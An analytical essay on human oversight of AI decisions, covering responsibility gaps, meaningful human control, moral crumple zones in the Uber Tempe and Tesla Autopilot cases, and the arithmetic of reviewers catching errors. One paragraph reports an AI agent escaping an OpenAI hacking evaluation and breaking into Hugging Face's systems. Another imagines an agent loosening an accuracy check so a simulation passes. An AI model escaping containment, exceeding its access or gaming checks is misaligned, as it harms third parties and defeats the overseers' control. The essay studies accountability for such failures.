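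The premise about prediction is most convincing for machines that keep learning while in use, but the benefits agency would probably train its system once, test it and leave it unchanged until the next version. Nobody could predict what it would propose for every household, but testers could estimate how often it would be wrong and which documents it handles badly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* summarises the argument as a matter of degree, which fits this case better: the less people can control or intervene in what a technology does, the less reasonable it is to hold them responsible for it.

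### How a supervisor could close it

A caseworker who reviews an AI system's proposals one at a time does not need to predict how the system will behave across 10,000 claims. They only have to judge whether to approve the proposal in front of them. If the system wrongly proposes refusing a claim and the caseworker approves it, the caseworker can answer for the refusal because they could have rejected the proposal.

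Rahwan also writes in *Society-in-the-Loop* (2017) that having a human in the loop lets people trust that somebody would bear the consequences of a harmful mistake and so have an incentive to avoid it. According to DeBardeleben, an AI system has no such incentive of its own. Engineers can retrain it, restrict it or shut it down after a failure, but it has no career or professional standing to protect when it acts.

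Matthias later gave a reason to doubt that supervision could close the gap. *From coder to creator* (2009) argues that people cannot supervise some learning machines because the machines' senses are too wide, their processing too fast and their memory too perfect. This seems too strong for the misread payslip, which any caseworker could check. It is more plausible if the system proposes refusing a claim because it resembles some of two million earlier ones, since no caseworker could repeat that comparison. Whether the caseworker closes the gap therefore depends on what they can know and do, which philosophers have tried to specify.

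### Tracking and tracing

The term *meaningful human control* came out of the debate about autonomous weapons. According to *Human-controllable AI* (Liu and Xu, 2025), the campaign group Article 36 introduced it in a 2013 report on British weapons, and by 2014 it was central to UN discussions. The term still has no generally accepted definition.

Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven gave the idea a philosophical basis in 2018. They drew on a theory by John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, who hold that people are morally responsible for an action when it comes from a mechanism that responds to reasons and that is their own. A driver who brakes on seeing a child meets this standard, but one whose foot hits the pedal during a seizure does not. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven adapted it into two conditions that a system must satisfy:

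- *Tracking*: the system responds to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts about its surroundings.
- *Tracing*: it is possible to trace the system's behaviour back to at least one person, in its design or its use, who can understand both what the system is capable of and that others may rightly hold them responsible for its effects.

The agency refuses claims because some applicants are not entitled to benefits. Its system's proposals reflect that reason if it proposes refusals when income exceeds the legal limit, but not if it proposes more refusals when people photograph their documents in poor light. A caseworker could correct individual mistakes of this kind, but would find it hard to notice the pattern while seeing one claim at a time.

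Tracing can fail even when many people are involved. For example, the engineers may assume that caseworkers check the dates on payslips, while the caseworkers assume that the system does. Each group understands part of the process, but nobody understands enough of it to answer for the misread payslip.

Neither condition requires anyone to approve each output. Liu and Xu describe meaningful human control as preserving accountability even when no operator has direct and constant control. An engineer or director with the right understanding could satisfy the tracing condition. A claimant may find this too permissive, because that person might never have to appear before any forum. Tracing identifies someone who could fairly answer for the outcome, and Bovens's model also requires someone able to make them do so.

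### The caseworker against four conditions

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, focus on the individual supervisor, so their account is easier to apply to a caseworker. They see reducing risk as the main aim of oversight, and they argue that an effective supervisor needs only causal power, epistemic access, self-control and fitting intentions.

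**Causal power** is the ability to make a relevant difference to the system or its effects. The caseworkers have it if an override stops the refusal, but not if the button fails or another department routinely reinstates whatever they block. Sterz and colleagues call such ineffective choices "pseudo-options". An unattractive option is still a real one, so a caseworker who has to fill in a tedious form to override the system still has causal power, though they may use it less.

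**Epistemic access** means knowing enough about the situation to decide well. The supervisor needs to understand, though not perfectly, what the system is doing, what could go wrong, which interventions are available and what each would lead to. For the misread payslip, a caseworker who sees only the words "income above limit" would not know enough, but one who can open the document and knows that the system sometimes confuses pay periods probably would. The supervisor also needs time to check the evidence. With four and a half minutes per claim, a caseworker could check a single payslip but probably not a self-employed builder's folder of invoices.

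Sterz and colleagues also warn that people who see a system's output first may selectively notice evidence that agrees with it. The agency could reduce this effect by showing the proposal only after the caseworker has reached a provisional decision, although that would take longer.

**Self-control** is the ability to choose any of the available actions and carry it out. Severe lack of sleep can remove it, as can a job so uneventful that a normal person's mind wanders. A caseworker who spends four and a half minutes on each claim would review about 100 in a working day, and a lapse on the ninetieth may be due more to the job than to the caseworker.

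**Fitting intentions** means wanting to reduce the risks that the supervisor is there to reduce. Malice rules this out, and an ordinary conflict of roles can too, as when the agency judges caseworkers by how many claims they clear. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) argues that designers cannot prevent bad intentions, but that satisfying work could make good ones more likely.

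Accountability can distort a supervisor's intentions. Sterz and colleagues suggest that feeling accountable may make people more attentive, but that someone who must file a report after each override may accept an output they distrust because they can't explain their doubts. An agency that wants honest decisions should probably ask supervisors to explain some approvals as well.

Sterz and colleagues argue that causal power, epistemic access and self-control are together enough for moral responsibility. They summarise effectiveness as moral responsibility plus fitting intentions. This means that accountability and reliability require different things of the caseworker. A caseworker who approves bad refusals out of spite is useless for reducing risk but fully responsible, and a manager would have every reason to discipline them. A well-meaning caseworker who could not have seen the payslip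 is not responsible for the misreading. (Sterz and colleagues caution that legal definitions of responsibility vary and may differ from theirs.)

Their account also allows several people to be responsible at once. If the director knew that four and a half minutes was too short for complicated claims and could have hired more staff, the director shares responsibility for the resulting errors.

People's own sense of responsibility may depend on similar things. *Don't blame me* (2026) describes an experiment in which people oversaw a drone that crashed. Participants who had no meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable than those who did, and saw a weaker causal link between themselves and the crash. People can feel blameless when they are to blame, but the result is still a reason to doubt that a caseworker with only pseudo-options would have the incentive Rahwan describes to be careful.

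### Is there really a gap?

Some philosophers think AI makes too many people responsible, not too few. Somebody chose the agency's training data, somebody accepted its test results, and somebody decided how long each review may take. DeBardeleben gives a recent example in which human choices mattered even though no human directed each step. In July 2026 an AI agent escaped from an internal OpenAI hacking evaluation and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face later reconstructed about 17,600 of the agent's actions over several days. OpenAI had instructed the agent to pursue advanced exploitation, made it less likely to refuse such tasks, and relied on containment that failed. DeBardeleben therefore thinks that saying the model "went rogue" puts accountability in the wrong place.

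This is a good objection to the premise about prediction. If the agency knows that about 2% of its refusals will be wrong, it can foresee that there will be errors, even though it can't foresee which refusals they will be. Similarly, a bus company can't foresee which brakes will fail, but it knows that some will, and we still hold it responsible for maintaining them.

But finding people to blame may not explain the decision. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021) divided the responsibility gap into gaps in culpability, moral accountability, public accountability and active responsibility, which concerns people's readiness to prevent harm. The director might be culpable for buying a poor system, but public accountability would still fail if nobody at the agency could tell the tribunal why it had refused this claimant. A caseworker who had read the file could remedy that failure by giving their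 own reasons.

### Could the agency answer instead?

An agency without any caseworkers could still be accountable, because the actor in Bovens's model can be an organisation. Nobody expects an autopilot or a medical device to explain itself to a court. The claimant might need only a tribunal with power over the agency, a right to contest the decision and a good record of how the agency reached it.

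DeBardeleben considers this objection partly right, but replies that organisational liability takes effect mainly after the harm unless the organisation turns it into preventive controls and evidence for later review before the system acts. The process that proposes an action should not also be its only approver and auditor. This reply is persuasive, but it supports independent checks in general, not necessarily a person who approves every claim.

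Green (2021) goes further and argues that policies requiring human oversight let vendors and agencies "shirk accountability" for the harm that algorithms do. Under Green's institutional alternative, an agency would first have to justify using an algorithm at all and provide empirical evidence for any human oversight it proposed. It could adopt the algorithm only after democratic review and approval. In Bovens's terms, the agency would face a forum with a veto. This review would expose the director's choices, which a tribunal hearing about one payslip might never examine, but it would not explain to the claimant why the agency refused them.

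A person can provide that explanation without having taken part in the original decision. The legal scholar Melanie Fink holds that people are not great at checking the accuracy of algorithmic outputs, but can provide the "ear" to which those affected are entitled (Leiden University, 2026). An appeals officer could do this afterwards by hearing the claimant, reopening the file and giving fresh reasons. This weakens the accountability argument for having a caseworker approve every claim. The argument is strongest where a wrong decision does harm that no later hearing can undo.

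### What a person's presence proves

The legal scholar Jake Goldenfein doubts that adding a person achieves any of the usual goals of human oversight. In *Three legal forms of human oversight of AI and ADM*, Goldenfein (2026) writes that empirical studies consistently find that oversight fails to improve performance, cannot subordinate automation to human agency, and wrongly makes individuals responsible. The claim about performance is stronger than that of Sterz and colleagues, who found mixed results.

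Goldenfein argues that the law creates three kinds of human overseer, the *final decision-maker*, the *system operator* and the *supply chain input*, with different consequences for accountability. At the benefits agency, the caseworker who approves refusals would be a final decision-maker, and a technician who watches the running system would be an operator. A reviewer paid per claim by the software vendor's subcontractor might be a supply chain input. The agency could call all three "human oversight" in its annual report. A tribunal could readily question the caseworker, but it might not know that the subcontractor's reviewer exists.

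On this account, managers can use oversight rules to balance compliance, efficiency and the distribution of accountability and liability. An agency could use them to shift responsibility to its caseworkers while keeping the important choices for itself. Manheim and Homewood likewise warn that some systems include people "to check a box" without respecting their judgement. Misleading language can help hide this. In *Humanwashing*, Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) compare indiscriminate talk of a human in the loop to greenwashing, in which companies exaggerate their environmental virtues.

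One can reply that this shows only that a person's presence is poor evidence of accountability. A caseworker who has the necessary power and knowledge, and who must explain refusals to a forum, does give the claimant some accountability. But the agency controls the staffing, what the screen shows and the penalties, and it has some reason to prefer a caseworker who can take the blame for an error but cannot prevent it. Researchers call this position a moral crumple zone. The agency's own description of the caseworker's role should therefore not settle whether the caseworker provides accountability.

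Redesigning that role may also mean giving something up. Chiodo, Müller and colleagues (2025), in *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop*, compare trivial monitoring, a single human action at the end of a process, and close interaction between person and AI. They argue that attributing legal responsibility and explaining the AI technically involve an unavoidable trade-off. This is awkward for an agency that needs both an explanation for the tribunal and someone to bear the consequences.

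### The demands on the supervisor

Accountability does not require the supervisor to catch most errors, but it does require that the supervisor:

- answers to a forum that can identify and question them, and whose judgement can have consequences for them;
- can give their own reasons for the decision, beyond repeating what the system proposed;
- can change the outcome in practice;
- sees the relevant evidence and knows the system's main weaknesses;
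- has enough time and attention to use that knowledge;
- faces blame only for what they could have known and changed, while others answer for the system's design and the caseload.

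## When the supervisor is blamed without having had control

After a failure, the person who was watching the system is usually much easier to find than the engineers and managers who shaped it, and can receive far more blame than their control over it justifies. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, the anthropologist Elish (2019) named this position after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. A moral crumple zone instead protects the technology's reputation by shifting blame onto the nearest human operator. Nobody has to intend this, although Elish allows that some organisations might.

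### How blame reaches the nearest person

One of Elish's main examples is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. The process has roughly four steps:

1. **An organisation automates a task and assigns a person to monitor it.** Computers control a modern airliner for most of a flight, but US regulations, for example, still make the pilot in command "directly responsible" for its operation.
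2. **The system runs for a long time without trouble.** The monitor's attention drifts and their skills fade. Two of the three pilots on Flight 447 had spent most of their flying hours in Airbus aircraft, where pilots do more monitoring than flying.
3. **The automation meets something it cannot handle, and the person has to take over.** Ice blocked the plane's airspeed sensors, so the autopilot handed control to the pilots amid a series of alarms. One pilot raised the nose, which made the plane stall. At the most extreme angles the computer rejected its own readings and stopped announcing the stall, so the warning came back whenever a pilot did the right thing and lowered the nose. The plane hit the water four minutes and 20 seconds after the sensors froze.
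4. **The inquiry, or the public's version of it, asks what the monitor did.** French investigators listed training and the system's feedback among the causes. American news reports led with the pilots' confusion, and a typical one mentioned only in its second half that Airbus knew about the icing problem and had begun replacing the sensors, though not yet on this plane.

Elish attributes part of the last step to how regulators certify autopilots. An autopilot counts as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified amount of time to take over, so when the handover goes wrong, only the pilot can officially have failed.

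Elish grants that the pilots should have had enough knowledge and time to recover from the stall, so their lack of control was a matter of degree. Elish chose the accidents to illustrate the idea, so they don't show how often supervisors are blamed for outcomes they had little control over.

The Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, is a clear counterexample. In the 1980s, it gave patients massive overdoses because of a software error. The press blamed the computer, and the lawsuits targeted the manufacturer. Elish suggests two reasons why the technicians escaped blame. First, the accidents became public almost two years after the first overdose, when investigators had already found fault with the manufacturer. Second, the technicians had no way of seeing that the machine had malfunctioned.

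A benefits agency's wrong refusals would probably also come to light slowly, so its caseworkers might avoid press coverage. But a single complaint could still lead to an internal inquiry, where the first thing a manager finds may be a caseworker's name next to the word "approved".

### The death in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo that Uber had converted into a self-driving test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona. She was pushing a bicycle across the road, away from any crossing. The Uber employee in the driver's seat was on the loop, meaning that the car drove itself and her job was to watch the road and take over in an emergency.

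The NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, published its final report on the crash, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian*, in 2019. The report reconstructs the last seconds before the collision from the car's data and footage from an inward-facing camera.

| Seconds before impact | The car's software | The operator |
|---|---|---|
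| 5.6 | Detects Herzberg and classifies her as a vehicle | Has just looked down towards her phone |
| 5.2 to 2.5 | Switches between "vehicle" and "other", then settles on "bicycle"; never predicts that she will cross the car's path | Looking down |
| 1.5 | Classifies her as an unknown object partly in the car's lane; plans to steer around her | Looking down |
| 1.2 | Registers an emergency; suppresses braking for one second and gives no alert | Looks up about one second before impact |
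| 0.2 | Sounds an alarm and plans to slow down gradually | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | Hands over control | Begins to steer, at 39 mph |

Each time the software reclassified Herzberg, it discarded her previous positions, so it could not detect that she was crossing the road. Its designers had also not accounted for pedestrians who cross outside a crosswalk.

Uber built in the one-second delay because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake or swerve violently for no reason, and it relied on the operator to deal with real emergencies. But the car did not alert her when the delay began, so she would have had to notice the danger by herself. The alarm that did sound came too late for anyone to act on it.

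Uber had also arranged for Volvo's own emergency braking to switch off whenever the self-driving system was on, partly because the two systems' radars might interfere. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movements with its system active. The car avoided her in 17 and slowed to under 10 mph before impact in the other three.

None of this excuses the operator, who was streaming a television show on her phone. While the car was moving on public roads, she spent 34% of the time looking down towards the phone, once for 26.5 seconds continuously. The NTSB calculated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and start to respond in time to prevent the crash. It named the operator's failure to monitor the road and the system as the probable cause.

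The investigators also found that Uber had made this failure more likely and more dangerous. About five months before the crash, it cut the operators in each car from two to one. Its cameras could have shown supervisors which operators were using phones, but the supervisors rarely reviewed the videos. The operator had completed the same route 73 times in autonomous mode, had never received a reprimand and had earned a performance award the previous quarter. The NTSB listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak oversight of operators and lack of measures against complacency as contributing factors. It also listed Herzberg's crossing while impaired by drugs and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing.

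The operator was being blamed well before these findings were published. The day after the crash, a newspaper quoted Tempe's police chief, who suspected that Uber was probably not at fault and would not rule out charges against the operator. The first official account of the software's failures came two months after the crash.

In 2019 an Arizona prosecutor found no basis for criminal charges against Uber as a company. A grand jury charged the operator with negligent homicide in 2020, and in 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment and received three years' supervised probation. Nobody else faced criminal charges. Uber had settled privately with members of Herzberg's family within two weeks of her death.

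Elish, who wrote before the charges, thought it reasonable to question whether anyone should have had the operator's job at all. But the operator had a working brake pedal and enough time to use it, so she does not fit the simple version of a moral crumple zone, in which the person blamed could have done little. She deserved some blame, but she received nearly all of the formal blame.

The different roles of the forums help to explain this. The NTSB examined Uber thoroughly, but it does not assign fault, and US law keeps its reports out of civil suits for damages. The criminal court could punish, but the operator was the only defendant. Because of the settlement, no civil jury compared her conduct with the company's. Uber did face some consequences, since Arizona suspended its testing there. When Uber resumed testing in December 2018, it kept Volvo's emergency braking on and put a second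 person back in its cars.

### A jury divides the fault

In *Benavides v. Tesla*, a civil jury did make that comparison. In April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, using Autopilot, a driver-assistance system that can steer and control speed but requires the driver to supervise it constantly. McGee dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car went through an intersection at about 62 mph and hit a parked SUV. Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, were standing beside the SUV. The crash killed her and severely injured him.

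In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami found McGee 67% responsible and Tesla 33% (Marquette Law School, 2025). The compensatory damages against Tesla were $19.5 million for Benavides's estate and $23.1 million for Angulo (Insurance Journal, 2026), which together are its third of about $129 million in total losses. The jury added $200 million in punitive damages, bringing Tesla's total to about $243 million. McGee had already settled with the plaintiffs.

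The plaintiffs argued that the car should have had three further technologies. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026), which supports Tesla, describes them as:

- geofencing, which would have stopped McGee from using Autopilot on that road;
- a camera to check that he was paying attention;
- automatic braking for hazards outside the car's lane.

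The first two concern the conditions in which a person supervises the system, and the third is a backup if supervision fails. McGee could not have added any of them, and a jury that asked only what the driver did would have had no reason to consider them.

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce replies that McGee was pressing the accelerator, which overrode the car's safety features, and that no car sold in 2019 would have prevented the crash. It argues that the verdict punishes Tesla for leaving out extra safety technology, and does so only because Tesla had included some, which may lead other manufacturers to include none. It also warns that braking for hazards outside the lane could make cars stop for hazards that don't exist and cause rear-end collisions.

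The point about the accelerator is strong, and presumably helps explain why the jury assigned McGee two-thirds of the fault. The rest of the argument is less convincing as a reason to assign him all of it. A manufacturer whose system depends on human attention can foresee that some customers will stop paying attention, and can also encourage them to stop. In 2015 Elon Musk described a new Tesla feature as "almost to the point where you can take your hands off", while insisting that drivers keep their hands on the wheel. Elish cites this as an example of a company promoting a car's autonomy while the human keeps all the responsibility.

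The verdict may not survive. Judge Beth Bloom refused to overturn it in February 2026, writing that the evidence "more than supports" the jury's decision, but Tesla has appealed to the 11th Circuit Court of Appeals. Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict* reports that the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia filed a brief on Tesla's side in July 2026. They want the court to reverse the judgment, or at least to limit the punitive damages to three times the compensatory damages Tesla owes, which would be about $128 million.

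Much of the difference between the two cases is due to the kind of court, so they don't show that attitudes to supervisors changed between 2018 and 2025. A criminal court decides whether a particular defendant is guilty, while a civil jury in Florida can divide responsibility by percentage. *Benavides* was also the first federal jury verdict on a fatal crash involving Autopilot. In 2023 two state juries in California had found for Tesla in Autopilot cases, one of them over a fatal crash, so a single verdict is weak evidence of how juries generally divide fault.

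### What experiments find about blame

Unlike real cases, experiments can vary one fact at a time. Awad, Levine and colleagues (2020), in *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes*, asked people about hypothetical crashes in cars that a human and a machine controlled together. One of them drove, and the other could step in. When only one made a mistake, participants mostly blamed that one, whether human or machine. When both made mistakes, as in Tempe, participants blamed the machine less than the human. This suggests that slanted news coverage is not the only cause of moral crumple zones, since the participants knew about both mistakes.

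A supervisor may also face blame for disagreeing with an AI system that turns out to be right. Bernstein, Sheppard and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists*, published in *NEJM AI*. More than 1,300 mock jurors each read about a patient suing a radiologist for missing a brain bleed or lung cancer on a scan, and judged whether the radiologist had met the duty of care. The researchers randomly varied whether the radiologist had used AI and, if so, what it had found. The table shows the share of participants who sided with the patient.

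| What the AI did | Brain bleed | Lung cancer |
|---|---|---|
| Found the abnormality that the radiologist missed | 73% | 79% |
| Missed it too | 50% | 64% |
| The radiologist used no AI | 56% | 65% |

The radiologist made the same mistake in every version. Compared with having no AI, having an AI that caught the mistake raised the share siding with the patient by 17 percentage points for the bleed and 14 for the cancer. When the AI also missed it, the share was slightly lower than with no AI, but the difference was not statistically significant, so the AI's agreement gave the radiologist no clear protection.

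Some participants were also told how often the AI was wrong. In the brain-bleed case, this made them more lenient towards a radiologist who had disagreed with the AI. That makes sense, because ignoring an alarm is more reasonable if many of the system's alarms are false. An organisation that wants its supervisors judged fairly should therefore keep figures on the system's errors and show them to whoever judges a disputed case.

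*When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021) describes an earlier experiment with broadly similar results. The researchers asked 2,000 American adults about a doctor whose treatment decision harmed a patient. Doctors could reduce their risk of liability by accepting an AI system's advice to provide standard care, but rejecting its advice to provide unusual care gave them no similar protection.

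Together, these results give supervisors a reason to follow the AI even when they have doubts. Suppose a caseworker overrides a proposed refusal and the claimant is later found to have been ineligible. The file will show that the system was right and the caseworker was wrong. If the caseworker instead approves a wrong refusal, the file will show that the system was wrong too. A caseworker who mainly wants to stay out of trouble may therefore override too rarely, and the agency will lose some of the independent judgement it hired them for.

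The mock jurors read short descriptions, heard no lawyers or expert witnesses, and did not deliberate. Participants in the radiology study also judged only the radiologist, so the study can't show whether they would have blamed the hospital or the software company if they had had the chance, as the jury in *Benavides* did.

### Can a named reviewer shield an organisation?

Critics of "humanwashing" argue that organisations benefit from a human reviewer even when the reviewer achieves little. Wilson and colleagues repeat Green's charge that oversight policies let agencies shirk accountability, and add that the phrase "human in the loop" makes a system sound safe without describing what the human does.

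Engineers originally used "loop" for a control circuit, in which information flows from a robot's sensors to a controller and instructions flow back to its motors. A human in that loop affects what the robot does. In everyday speech, someone who is "kept in the loop" receives information but usually doesn't need to act on it. Wilson and colleagues argue that discussions of AI decisions confuse the two meanings. An agency could truthfully say that its caseworkers are in the loop because every refusal appears on their screens, and the public could think the caseworkers control the refusals.

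The law can reward a company for saying only that its system has a human in the loop, since the GDPR's rules on automated decisions do not apply when a human takes part. According to Wilson and colleagues, the EU's proposed AI Liability Directive would have created a similar incentive, because it excluded systems in which a human played a role. The European Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025.

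Wilson and colleagues show that organisations have an incentive to do this, but they do not measure how often it happens, and they call for surveys and fieldwork on what reviewers actually do. The court cases are mixed evidence on whether a named reviewer protects an organisation. In Tempe, the operator's presence probably helped keep Uber out of the criminal courts, since prosecutors had an obvious individual to charge. In *Benavides*, McGee accepted blame and the jury assigned him most of the fault, but Tesla still lost. Courts in the Uber and Ola drivers' cases in Amsterdam also scrutinised the companies' descriptions of their human reviewers. A named reviewer seems to protect an organisation best when nobody with the power to impose consequences examines the organisation itself.

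### When personal liability is reasonable

Defenders of personal liability can reply that it makes supervisors careful. DeBardeleben gives the example of a scientist who could make a failing computer simulation finish by loosening a check on its accuracy. Knowing that the shortcut may damage their career discourages the scientist from taking it. If an AI agent ran the simulation and nobody working with it had anything at stake, nobody close to the decision would have a personal reason to refuse the shortcut.

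Professionals have also long been held responsible for the tools they use. A surgeon cannot blame the scalpel, and an accountant who signs false accounts cannot simply blame the spreadsheet. It would be odd if a radiologist could escape responsibility for a careless reading just by buying software.

This reply works when the supervisor has a practical way to prevent the harm. The operator in Tempe could easily have put her phone away, and a rule that excused her would give the next operator less reason to watch the road. But the threat of prosecution did not keep her attentive, and the NTSB describes prolonged distraction as a typical effect of automation complacency, the tendency to monitor a system less closely when it rarely fails. Penalties can discourage someone from choosing to watch television, but they probably do much less to keep a conscientious person's mind from wandering in the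 third hour of an uneventful shift.

The comparison with professionals also depends on powers that many supervisors of AI lack. A surgeon can usually reject a defective instrument, and an accountant can refuse to sign. Their training and professional standing make it easier to refuse. DeBardeleben notes that we trust a doctor partly because of the profession and the hospital behind them, so even the standard example of individual responsibility relies on institutions. A benefits caseworker who did not choose the system, cannot see its error rate and must clear about 100 claims a day also signs off on decisions, but otherwise has little in common with these professionals.

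It is therefore reasonable to hold a caseworker personally liable for carelessly approving a wrong refusal they could have stopped, but not if stopping it would have required ignoring the agency's targets. The organisation should remain liable in both cases, because only Uber could have put a second operator in the car and only the agency's managers can lower the caseload.

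## What reliability demands: the arithmetic of catching errors

A reviewer can correct an AI system's errors, but can also override the system when it was right. Three numbers determine whether the reviewer makes decisions more reliable overall:

- *e*, the AI's error rate;
- *h*, the share of the AI's errors that the reviewer corrects;
- *f*, the share of the AI's correct outputs that the reviewer wrongly overrides.

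Two kinds of error remain after review. The reviewer misses some of the AI's errors, which make up *e*(1 − *h*) of all outputs, and introduces new ones, which make up (1 − *e*)*f*. The error rate after review is therefore

*e*(1 − *h*) + (1 − *e*)*f*.

This is lower than *e* only if the reviewer corrects more errors than they introduce, that is, if *eh* > (1 − *e*)*f*. The two are equal when *e* = *f*/(*h* + *f*). Below that error rate, the AI would make fewer errors without the reviewer.

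Suppose the benefits agency's caseworkers correct 60% of the system's errors and wrongly override 5% of its correct proposals. The break-even error rate is then 0.05/0.65, or about 7.7%. The table shows a week's 10,000 claims under two systems, one with an error rate above break-even and one below.

| | AI wrong on 10% of claims | AI wrong on 2% of claims |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong proposals | 1,000 | 200 |
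| Wrong proposals that caseworkers correct | 600 | 120 |
| Wrong proposals that they miss | 400 | 80 |
| Correct proposals that they wrongly override | 450 | 490 |
| Wrong decisions after review | 850 | 570 |

With the worse system, the caseworkers prevent 150 wrong decisions a week. With the better one, they add 370. (A correction counts towards *h* only if the final decision is right. A caseworker who spots a wrong refusal and then pays the wrong amount has only swapped one error for another.)

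### Why a better AI can make the same reviewer harmful

The caseworkers are equally skilled in both columns. The better system gives them fewer errors to catch and slightly more correct proposals to wrongly override. Their overrides are right 57% of the time when the AI is wrong on 10% of claims, but only 20% of the time when it is wrong on 2%.

Sterz and colleagues note the irony that organisations often adopt AI to overcome the imperfections of human experts, then ask the same experts to oversee it. A reviewer who is less accurate than the AI can still help by overriding it only on good evidence. But if a caseworker decides every claim from scratch, gets 10% of them wrong, and always prefers their own answer, the agency will have a 10% error rate however good its AI is.

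A better AI may also leave errors that are harder to catch, which lowers *h*. Edakoth, Howard and colleagues (2026), in *Detection of false positives by human reviewers*, found this with face recognition, where a system reports a match if two photographs are similar enough. Raising the required similarity reduces the number of false matches, but those that remain involve people who look more alike. The researchers showed 801 untrained volunteers pairs of faces chosen using four commercial systems. The volunteers accepted 8.5% of the systems' false matches at the loosest setting and 21% at the strictest.

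The strict setting is still much better at preventing false matches, since the systems make only about a hundredth as many. But the volunteers also failed to recognise a third of the genuine matches. With *h* at 79% and *f* at 33%, review would reduce total errors only if more than about 29% of the systems' matches were false. The researchers picked difficult pairs, so the break-even rate in ordinary use is probably lower.

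### When some errors cost more than others

The calculation so far treats a missed error and a wrong override as equally bad. A missed error might instead do five times as much harm, perhaps because it usually leaves an eligible household without money, while a wrong override usually pays someone too much. Review would then be worthwhile if 5*eh* is greater than (1 − *e*)*f*, and the break-even rate would fall from 7.7% to 1.6%.

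This reverses the conclusion about the better system. Without review, its 200 errors do 1,000 units of harm. With review, the 80 missed errors do 400 units and the 490 wrong overrides do 490, for a total of 890. Review therefore reduces the harm but raises the number of wrong decisions from 200 to 570. Reliability requires both few errors and few serious ones, and the agency can't achieve both in this case.

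Review also takes time. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) recommends reviewing an output only if the review costs less than the loss it is expected to prevent. Reviewing the worse system's outputs lowers the chance of a wrong decision from 10% to 8.5%. If all errors are equally bad, a ten-minute review is then worthwhile only if a wrong decision causes a loss equivalent to more than 11 hours' work (ten minutes divided by 0.015).

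When an AI makes few enough errors, checking its work isn't worth the time, even if the reviewer never spoils a correct output. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) models a worker who checks an AI's drafts, with each extra minute less likely to reveal an error than the last. In one example, an error takes five minutes to find on average and ten to repair, while a missed error wastes ten hours. Checking is then worthwhile only if the AI is wrong more than 0.85% of the time.

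Above that rate, improving the AI saves time but doesn't reduce the number of errors that escape, because a rational worker responds to a better AI by checking less. This result depends on the worker knowing the AI's error rate and caring about escaped errors as much as the organisation does. A caseworker with a target of 100 claims a day may stop checking much sooner.

### Sensitivity and the threshold for intervening

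Caseworkers could catch every error by overriding every proposal, so a legal minimum for the share of errors caught would achieve little without a limit on wrong overrides. They could also avoid all wrong overrides by approving every proposal.

Signal detection theory describes this trade-off by separating how well people can tell two things apart from how readily they choose one answer. Sorkin and Woods (1985), in *Systems with Human Monitors*, applied it to people who monitor automated factories, flight decks and power plants. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, apply it to overseeing AI, including detecting unfair outputs. To detect those, someone must first choose a standard of fairness.

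Suppose a caseworker rates how suspicious each proposal looks and overrides any that score above a certain threshold. Wrong proposals tend to score higher than correct ones, but the two groups overlap. A correct proposal can look odd because the household is unusual, and a wrong one can look ordinary. *Decision making from economic and signal detection perspectives* (Lynn, Wormwood and colleagues, 2015) explains that such a threshold produces four possible outcomes, which for the caseworker are a caught error, a missed error, a wrong override and a correct approval.

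*Sensitivity*, written *d*′, is the distance between the averages of the two groups. If both follow bell curves with the same spread, then

*d*′ = Φ⁻¹(*h*) − Φ⁻¹(*f*),

where Φ⁻¹ turns a share into a position on the standard bell curve. For the caseworkers, this is 0.25 − (−1.64), or about 1.9. The face recognition volunteers scored 1.81 at the loosest setting and 1.24 at the strictest.

The next table keeps the caseworkers' sensitivity at 1.9 and changes only their threshold.

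| Correct proposals wrongly overridden (*f*) | Errors corrected (*h*) | Wrong decisions if AI errs on 10% | Wrong decisions if AI errs on 2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| No review | – | 1,000 | 200 |
| 10% | 73% | 1,169 | 1,034 |
| 5% | 60% | 850 | 570 |
| 1% | 33% | 756 | 231 |
| 0.1% | 12% | 892 | 186 |

If caseworkers cut their wrong overrides from 5% to 1% without becoming more skilled, the share of errors they correct also falls, from 60% to about 33%. With the worse system, the number of wrong decisions drops from 850 to 756. But if a missed error is five times as harmful as a wrong override, total harm rises from 2,450 units to about 3,420, so the agency should prefer the lower threshold for overriding.

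With the better system, a high enough threshold stops the caseworkers from doing net harm, but they would then prevent only about 14 wrong decisions by reviewing 10,000 claims.

The best threshold depends on how common errors are and what each kind costs. In a simplified version of the formula given by Peh, Dodgson and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed*, a reviewer should override when the evidence is at least

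((1 − *e*)/*e*) × (cost of a wrong override/cost of a missed error)

times as likely to appear with a wrong proposal as with a correct one. If the costs are equal, this ratio is 9 for the worse system and 49 for the better one. If missed errors are five times as costly, the better system's ratio falls to about 10. A software update that changes the error rate therefore changes the best threshold too, even if the screen looks the same.

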